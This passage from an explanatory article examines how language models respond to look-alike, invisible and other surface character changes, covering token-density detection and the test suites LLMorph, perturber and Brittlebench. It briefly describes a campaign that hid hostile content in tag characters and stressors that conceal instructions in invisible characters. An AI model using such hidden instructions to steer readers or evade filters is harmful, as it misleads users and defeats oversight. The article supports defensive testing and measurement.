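These accuracies are high, but five in six prompts were encoded, so a program that called every prompt encoded would already be right 84% of the time. An accuracy of 99.7% means about 365 errors. If all of these errors were ordinary prompts, the method wrongly flagged 365 of the 19,816 ordinary prompts, or 1.8%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would flag 18,000 of them.

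Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on encoded text, not look-alikes, but the contract test suggests how it would do on look-alikes. Replacing 57% of the contract's lowercase letters made it take about five times as many tokens. An increase that large would lower ordinary English from 4.8 characters per token to roughly 0.9, far below any of the cut-offs. But altering only 16 key words raised GPT-5.2's token count by 9%, which would lower characters per token only to about 4.4, well within the normal range.

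To find short encoded passages, the researchers also moved a window of five tokens along the text and applied the cut-off to each position. This creates many more chances for a false alarm. Suppose that one ordinary five-token stretch in a thousand falls below the cut-off, perhaps because it contains a rare name or a serial number. A 1,000-token document has 200 such stretches end to end, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

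1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

if the stretches are independent. The true rate could be higher or lower, and it will depend on the type of text, since Roberts and colleagues found far fewer characters per token in emoji than in essays.

Languages cause a larger problem. The method became much weaker on Chinese and Arabic, which often have few characters per token without any encoding. Zychlinski and Kainan's solution is to run a second tokenizer, such as GPT-2's, which learned mainly from English. It splits many foreign characters into separate bytes, and a lone byte usually displays as a replacement symbol when a program converts it back into text. Adding up the lengths of the separately converted tokens and dividing by the length of the original gives a ratio:

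total length of converted tokens ÷ length of the text

If each token is converted to text separately, the ratio of the resulting characters to the original characters is 1 for ordinary English. The Chinese for "how are you", 你好吗, has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens, and each token converts to at least one character, so the ratio is at least 2. This separates foreign text from encoded English, but an English sentence with a few look-alike characters also contains foreign characters, so a service that accepts many languages still needs a test for words that mix alphabets.

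### Rewriting, flagging and rejecting

When a program finds something unusual in a text, it can rewrite the text, flag it for closer inspection, or reject it. Rejecting works best when the sender can easily try again. paultendo recommends rejecting usernames that contain look-alike characters, since the user can pick another name. He advises against silently rewriting the name, and the Unicode standard also says that look-alike mappings should not be used to normalise identifiers.

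With documents, the person who suffers from a rejection often didn't add the characters. Sonnet's refusals to review a clean contract inside gibberish are an example. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how often the unusual feature is a sign of something harmful. Let *p* be the probability that a message with the feature is hostile, *M* the cost of delivering a hostile message and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Rejecting is cheaper on average when

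*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*)

If blocking a harmless message is ten times as bad as delivering a hostile one, *p* has to exceed 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

Microsoft's figures show how quickly *p* can change. Before 9 February, most messages with tag characters outside flag emoji were harmless, and many came from security software or from researchers testing the characters, so rejecting them all would have been a mistake. During the campaign, about 96% of such messages belonged to it, enough to justify rejecting them even at that ratio of costs.

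But the calculation changes if other filters have already done their work. Take 100 matching messages, of which 96 are hostile, and suppose that the other layers stop 99% of those and none of the remaining four. About one hostile message is left among five, so *p* is only

0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 4) ≈ 19%

Rejecting the remaining messages would then block four harmless ones for each hostile one. This assumes the four are harmless, which Microsoft doesn't establish for every unrelated sender. The ratio suggests that a strange character is more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to reject a message that has passed every other test.

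Flagging keeps the text intact and lets a person or a slower program decide whether it is a problem. Unusual characters may have an innocent explanation, such as a quotation in Russian. But somebody has to act on the flags, and a team that receives thousands a day will soon ignore them.

Rewriting the text causes the least disruption and suits search engines and filters, which need a plain copy to compare, but it hides the alterations. A lawyer who receives a cleaned contract can't tell that somebody had altered every "indemnify", and GPT-5.2's correct summaries didn't reveal it either. A service that rewrites text can avoid this problem by keeping the original and recording which characters it changed, so that a reader can see the alterations and undo a wrong correction.

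## How test suites find and measure inconsistency

After retraining a model or cleaning its input text, a developer still has to check whether the change helped. One way is to ask the model questions with known answers, but people have to write and check those answers, and most contracts, emails and web pages come without any. A tester can avoid this by asking the same question twice, once in its original form and once with a stressor applied. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

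### Comparing a model with itself

Software engineers introduced this method, called metamorphic testing, in 1998. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 8,317 but does know that −8,317 must have the same square. If the program gives different results for the two numbers, it has a fault.

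The general rule links a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) is true, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must be true

In the squaring example, Rᵢ is "x₂ is −x₁" and Rₒ is "the results are equal". For a stressor, Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ with some characters changed but the same meaning", and Rₒ is "the answers have the same meaning". The requirement f(s(x)) = f(x) is therefore one case of this rule.

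Other tests require the answer to change. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse the model's verdict on it, and putting the nouns and adjectives of a film review in capitals should make the model rate the feeling as stronger. These tests detect a model whose answers hardly depend on its input, such as one that always answers "yes" and would therefore pass every test for equal answers.

In one example, Cho and colleagues told a November 2023 version of GPT-4 that a man was playing the flute into a microphone and asked whether it followed that he was playing at a concert. GPT-4 correctly answered that he might or might not be. When they reworded both sentences without changing the meaning, it answered that the conclusion did follow.

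Researchers were late to apply the method to language software. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers published up to June 2024 and found 44 that defined such relations for language tasks, none from before 2018. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published CheckList early in this period, in the 2020 paper *Beyond Accuracy*. The suite tests how a model behaves when someone makes targeted edits to a text while controlling the effect on its meaning.

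The 44 papers contained 191 different relations. A few replace characters with visually similar ones, which researchers had used to test content filters.

### LLMorph

Cho and colleagues built a free tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of the 191 relations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes how it works. The tester supplies a model, a list of texts, a task such as answering questions about a passage, and the relations to test. For each text, the program creates an altered version, sends both versions to the model with identical instructions, and compares the answers. Labels from a fixed set must match exactly. For free-form answers, a small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the program accepts two answers as equivalent if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8.

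In one example, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a passage saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The passage doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". After LLMorph added spaces at random, GPT-4o replied "cirque".

The main study tested GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Hermes 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. Across 561,267 comparisons, the models broke the relation under test 18% of the time on average. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes.

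The texts came from collections with answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each original text was right. The shares below are rounded.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 37% of cases. The comparison missed about 73% of these (27 ÷ 37) because the model gave an equally wrong answer to the altered text. Metamorphic testing is therefore a poor substitute for an answer key when one exists. Cho and colleagues point to the 11% in the lower left as faults that the key missed, but they used the key only on the original texts. If a stressor keeps the meaning, the same key also applies to the altered text, and scoring both versions would have found many of those faults.

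Some of the reported failures are also false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 of them by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. In a question about Chile, for instance, an excessive edit turned "capital" into "apitpul". Another cause was that the similarity measure sometimes failed to treat two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as equivalent. If 62% of all failures were real, the average failure rate would fall from 18% to about 11%. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation.

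### The steps of a full test

LLMorph adds spaces, makes typing errors and swaps letters for digits, but the 36 relations don't include invisible characters or look-alikes from other alphabets. A test of those needs more careful records, because a person who inspects the results can't see what changed. A full test has six steps:

1. Choose the items, and keep everything around them fixed. The instructions and the answer options stay identical, byte for byte, so that only the question changes.
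2. Apply one stressor with a recorded seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the same seed always alters the same letters.
3. Confirm that the meaning is intact.
4. Record the code points and the token count of both versions.
5. Run both versions on the same model with the same settings, several times each.
6. Compare the answers item by item.

Applying one stressor at a time matters because the result of combining stressors can depend on their order. For example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while deleting the space first gives "Helloworld".

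The table shows a possible record for a question in which a Cyrillic o replaces the Latin o in "not". The numbers are invented, and the tokenizer has a separate token for the Cyrillic letter.

| | Original | With stressor |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | 41 | 41 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 41 | 42 |
| Tokens | 9 | 11 |
| Answers in three runs | B, B, B | B, C, B |

The token count shows whether the stressor reached the model. If a provider normalises text on arrival, or deletes invisible characters as OpenAI may do with tag characters, the model receives the plain question and will seem robust. The count will be 9 in both columns. The other rows show whether the test program did what the tester intended.

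The record also helps separate the effects of unusual characters from those of token density. If answers change on items whose token count stayed the same, density can't be the reason.

### A shared catalogue of stressors

Researchers usually program their own stressors, so two studies of "typos" may use quite different edits. To address this, IBM released a catalogue of ready-made stressors in October 2026. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes 68 of them in 11 families, including typing errors, layout, padding at the start and end of a text, paraphrases, and changes to the structure of data files. The character family contains look-alikes, full-width letters and zero-width spaces, along with more visible changes such as random capitals and missing vowels.

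The software, perturber, only alters text and doesn't run or score a model. A tester names one stressor and a seed and gets back the altered text. Most of the stressors follow fixed rules, and Tran confirmed that these gave identical results in 20 repeats with each of five seeds. A language model writes the paraphrases and similar rewrites, which can vary, so a tester should save them instead of generating them again.

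Tran marks eight of the 68 stressors as out of scope for robustness tests, including those that hide instructions in comments or invisible characters. A look-alike character is in scope because the reader still sees the same question. If a model obeys a hidden instruction, however, its answer changes because the input contains a different request. Developers can still use these stressors to test their defences.

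Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts to check whether the in-scope stressors keep the meaning. The average same-meaning rate was 0.67 for stressors in scope and 0.15 for those out of scope. Changes to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation-mark style scored 1.00, and word-level changes such as typos scored 0.74.

The character family scored low. Tran explains that these stressors deliberately alter the surface of the text while a reader can still recover the meaning. But the judge is a language model, so it receives the same broken tokens as the model under test, not the text as a reader sees it. If it can't put a word back together, it may rate the meaning as changed, and the low score could then reflect the judge's own lack of robustness. In other cases the judge may be right, since some stressors in the family, such as deleting vowels, also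 make a text harder for people to read. An average for the whole family can't separate these cases.

Look-alikes and invisible characters allow a better check. The tester knows exactly which characters changed and can either show people both versions on a screen or compare the skeletons of the two versions. Skeletons are forms that the Unicode Consortium defines for recognising confusable strings. Neither method is enough for invisible characters in languages such as Persian, so someone who reads the language has to check those.

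The judge may also be too lenient. In one pair it accepted, the original begins with a question about what the capital of France is, and the altered version begins "Why did the capital of France", which is hard to read as the same question. The check also used only six original texts, one or two of which were data files, so the rates are better evidence that the method works in principle than of how safe each stressor is. Tran acknowledges this and adds that the check exposed two software faults, which have since been corrected.

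The "confusable words" stressor in the catalogue swaps words that people mix up, such as "their" and "there" or "of" and "off". It uses ordinary letters, not the look-alike characters in Unicode's confusables data. In one example, a model correctly chose wind as the answer to "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" but chose snow when "of" became "off". Tran also reports that one such swap changed an answer while the token count stayed at 20, so an answer can change without an increase in token density.

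### Brittlebench

The largest recent test of ordinary surface changes is Meta's *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which applied 15 such changes to six sets of multiple-choice questions. The changes are typos, missing or extra spaces, deleted function words, padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, added phrases such as a persona, and paraphrases. None uses look-alike, styled or invisible characters. TokSuite tests those characters, but mostly on much smaller models.

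The default settings are fairly harsh. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and padding adds five characters before the question and five after it. The program leaves formulas unchanged because a typo in an equation would change the problem.

Romanou and colleagues count an altered question's meaning as intact if it still has the same correct answer and contains everything needed to find it. They used GPT-5 to judge 2,400 questions altered by the four stressors most likely to change the meaning, and it found only five failures. Three human experts mostly agreed with it on a smaller sample. The pass rate of about 0.998 is far above the 0.74 that Tran's judge gave to word-level changes, although the two catalogues of changes overlap. The judges were asked different questions, and a text full of errors can still be answerable even if a judge might not call it equivalent to the original.

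The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and an August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On the unaltered questions, Claude scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0%.

| Stressor | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Function words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
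| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Padding with quotation marks | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Padding with spaces | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Reworded with other vocabulary | −0.1 | −4.8 |

Claude lost the most from extra spaces inside the text, which would hardly hinder a person, but it handled rewording much better than GPT-5. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

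Tran gives 12% as the largest drop in Brittlebench. This matches the March 2026 version, but the October version contains larger drops. With no worked examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of 21.6 points, or about 50% in relative terms. With worked examples, the same padding cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 27.3 points.

These extreme results are probably weak evidence of what the models understood. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, below the roughly 20 to 25% that blind guessing would get. The model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. That is still a fault, but a developer might fix it by changing the required answer format.

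The scoring method matters at least as much as the stressors. Between the March and October versions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unaltered questions, without worked examples, rose from 54.8% to 81.5%, probably because the scoring method changed. The March version compared the probabilities of the listed options, while the October version describes letting the model reason and then reading its answer from a marked line.

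Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on writing code, and both failed almost completely. With word-level stressors, Qwen3-32B's success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors from the question into their code, and a program with a space in the middle of a variable name doesn't run. A stressor that is harmless in a science question can therefore change the meaning of a programming question, because code depends on exact spelling.

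### Changed rankings

Customers often choose between models by comparing test scores. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each task before and after applying each stressor, and found that a single stressor changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Tran describes this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which makes the effect sound larger than it is, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any one of them is enough to change the ranking.

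The size of the changes shows up better in a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is reversed. For six models it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ 35

If two neighbours swap places, each moves one rank, so ρ = 1 − 2 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.94. Without worked examples, typos gave an average correlation of 0.82, about what three such swaps would give. Padding with line breaks gave the lowest, 0.63.

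The models' scores were also close to begin with. In the March version, three of the six models averaged between 46.9% and 48.7%, and the other three between 54.8% and 58.4%. A lead of one or two points on a clean test is therefore a weak reason to prefer one of these models, but the result doesn't suggest that a typing error would put a weak model ahead of a far stronger one.

### Flips that cancel out

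Flips in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy. If a stressor turns 25 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right among 1,000 items, accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 5% (50 items).

The usual statistical test for paired results of this kind, McNemar's test, doesn't find these flips either. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, it calculates

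χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If flips in both directions were equally likely, McNemar's test would give a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. Here the value is (25 − 25)² ÷ 50 = 0. With 40 flips to wrong and 10 to right, it would be 30² ÷ 50 = 18, although the number of flips is the same. The test can show that a stressor lowers accuracy, but not that the answers are stable.

Romanou and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on 83,870 questions. Claude answered 3,413 questions correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 only without it. The test statistic is about 788, far larger than chance would explain. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points overall, but 5.8% of the answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Reasoning did little to protect against typos, deleted words and extra spaces, which lowered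 accuracy by 2.8 points without it and 2.4 points with it.

The swapped words in perturber's catalogue are a real example of flips that nearly cancel out. Tran reports that they changed about 50 of each model's answers to 1,172 science questions but lowered accuracy by only 0.85 points on average, or about 10 questions. If all 50 changes were flips between right and wrong, a typical model lost about 30 right answers and gained 20. McNemar's test would give 10² ÷ 50 = 2, which is not significant. These results are a preview of a longer study, and Tran doesn't name the models.

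Flip counts require the same items in both conditions. SyntaxBench compared English words with random strings, so it can report a difference in accuracy but cannot count flips.

### Dividing up the variance

A flip rate compares two versions of a question. With 15 stressors there are 16 versions, including the original, and Brittlebench summarises them in a single brittleness score. Let Y be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly in version *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y, a measure of how much the results differ, has two parts:

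total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part is the variance of each item's average score over all versions. It is large if some questions are always easy for the model and others always hard. The second part measures how much the results for the same item vary from version to version. Romanou and colleagues write the formula as

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

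where D stands for the item, P for the version, and E for an average. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Two models can both average 75% in different ways. Model A answers the same three quarters of the items correctly in every version and always gets the rest wrong. Model B answers half of the items correctly in every version and the other half correctly in only half of the versions.

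| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the items | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, ½, ½ |
| Variance between items | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Variance within items | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total variance | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brittleness score | 0 | 2/3 |

The items that model B gets right half the time each have a variance of ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the others have none, so the average is 0.125. Dividing this by the total variance gives 0.125 ÷ 0.1875 = 2/3. The 75% score alone doesn't show this difference between the models. It matters to users because they can at least learn which questions model A gets wrong.

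In Brittlebench, the brittleness score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score is the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that occurred within items, so a score of one half doesn't mean that the stressors halved a model's performance.

Interpreting the score also requires knowing the model's accuracy, because the total variance depends on accuracy alone. If a model is right in a share *a* of all cases, the total is *a*(1 − *a*), which becomes very small as *a* approaches 1. Suppose model C is always right on 96% of items and right half the time on the other 4%. Its accuracy is 98%, and its brittleness score is 0.01 ÷ 0.0196, or about 0.51. Model D is always right on 40% of items, always wrong on 40%, and right half the time on 20%. Its score is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20. Model C's score is more than twice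 model D's, even though model D has five times as many unstable items.

Lack of knowledge also raises the brittleness score. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would average about 25% on every item. There would be almost no variance between items, so its score would be close to 1. Romanou and colleagues found that more than half of the variance on two question sets, MMLU and GPQA, came from the stressors. They suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these sets, which leaves robustness as the main difference. Guessing by the weaker models could also explain the result for GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions.

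The score also depends on the choice of stressors. The researchers acknowledge that a harsher set would increase the variance within items for every model. Scores from different suites therefore aren't comparable. Like a flip rate, the score doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Running the unchanged text again

All these measures assume that the stressor caused the changes. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even if the question doesn't. If a model has a probability *p* of answering an item correctly on each run, two runs of the same text will differ between right and wrong with a probability of

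2*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model is right half the time on 100 of 1,000 items and always gives the same answer to the rest. Two runs will then differ on about 100 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 items, with about 25 flips in each direction. The example of the stressor that left accuracy unchanged had the same result, so without a second run of the original questions, nobody could tell whether that stressor had any effect.

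Using the lowest randomness setting reduces variation in a model's answers but may not eliminate it. Cho and colleagues note that some models' answers can still vary, for example when two tokens have equal scores. Scoring the probabilities of listed options, as Tran did, avoids most of this variation because the model doesn't choose words at random.

One of LLMorph's relations, "no transformation", sends the model the same text twice. The table compares its failure rate with those of some other relations, averaged over all three models and all four tasks.

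| Change to the text | Relation broken |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 10% |
| Letters replaced with similar digits and symbols | 11% |
| Spaces added | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Keyboard slips | 21% |
| Characters replaced at random | 23% |

Answers were inconsistent in 12% of cases when extra spaces were added, which looks minor next to the 10% for unchanged text. Without that baseline, the 12% would be alarming. Paraphrases and typing errors clearly had some effect.

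The two-point difference for spaces is approximate because the mix of tasks differed. Some tasks have two-part inputs, and the researchers altered each part separately and then both together, which gave those tasks more weight in most rows. Judging by the published counts, the task with the highest failure rate, identifying how two things in a text are related, supplied about 19% of the comparisons for unchanged text but only 9% of those for added spaces. With equal weights, the baseline would probably be below 10% and the effect of spaces somewhat larger.

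Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 comparisons that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed every time, and 39% failed in no more than half of the runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, since most failures recurred in the majority of runs. But they didn't rerun the comparisons that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another try. A tester who wants to know how often a stressor changes an answer needs to distinguish a failure that occurs in three runs out of ten from one that always occurs.

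Repetition doesn't filter out every false alarm either. Among the failures the researchers checked by hand, 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of false alarms caused by badly altered text. This makes sense because if a stressor has destroyed the text's meaning, the model's answer will differ from its answer to the original on every run. A tester who kept only the most consistent failures would collect many broken questions, so repeated runs can't replace the check on meaning.

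With several runs of each version, the variance has three parts instead of two. Let *p* now be the probability of a correct answer to one version of one item:

total variance = variance between items + variance of *p* between versions of an item + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The last part is the variation from run to run. It matters for model B, which was right half the time on half of its items. On those items, the model may always answer some versions correctly and always fail on others. Then *p* is 1 or 0, the second part is 0.125 and the last is zero. Or it may have an even chance of being right on every run, whatever the version. Then *p* is always ½, the second part is zero and the last is 0.125. The model is sensitive to wording only in the first case, but with a single run of each version the two cases look almost the same.

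Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and for this reason describe their brittleness scores as upper bounds. Of the 12 stressors other than padding, 10 lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.6 to 5.7 points, though they range from spaces around punctuation marks to complete paraphrases. The three kinds of padding changed it by less than one point. GPT-5 may do a few points worse whenever the wording changes, or something else may have differed between the original run and most of the later ones, such as an update by OpenAI. A second run of the original questions alongside the paraphrases would have shown which explanation was right.

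Claude's gain of 1.5 points from padding with spaces raises a similar doubt, since it is hard to see how five spaces at each end of a question could help. If random variation can produce a gain of that size, it could also produce several of the smaller drops in the table.

Repeated runs are expensive. Running 1,000 items in 16 versions five times takes 80,000 answers per model, compared with 16,000 for a single run. A tester who can't afford that could use fewer stressors. Running only the original and one stressed version, five times each, takes 10,000 answers. Alternating between the two versions during the test would spread the effect of any change in the provider's service evenly over both.
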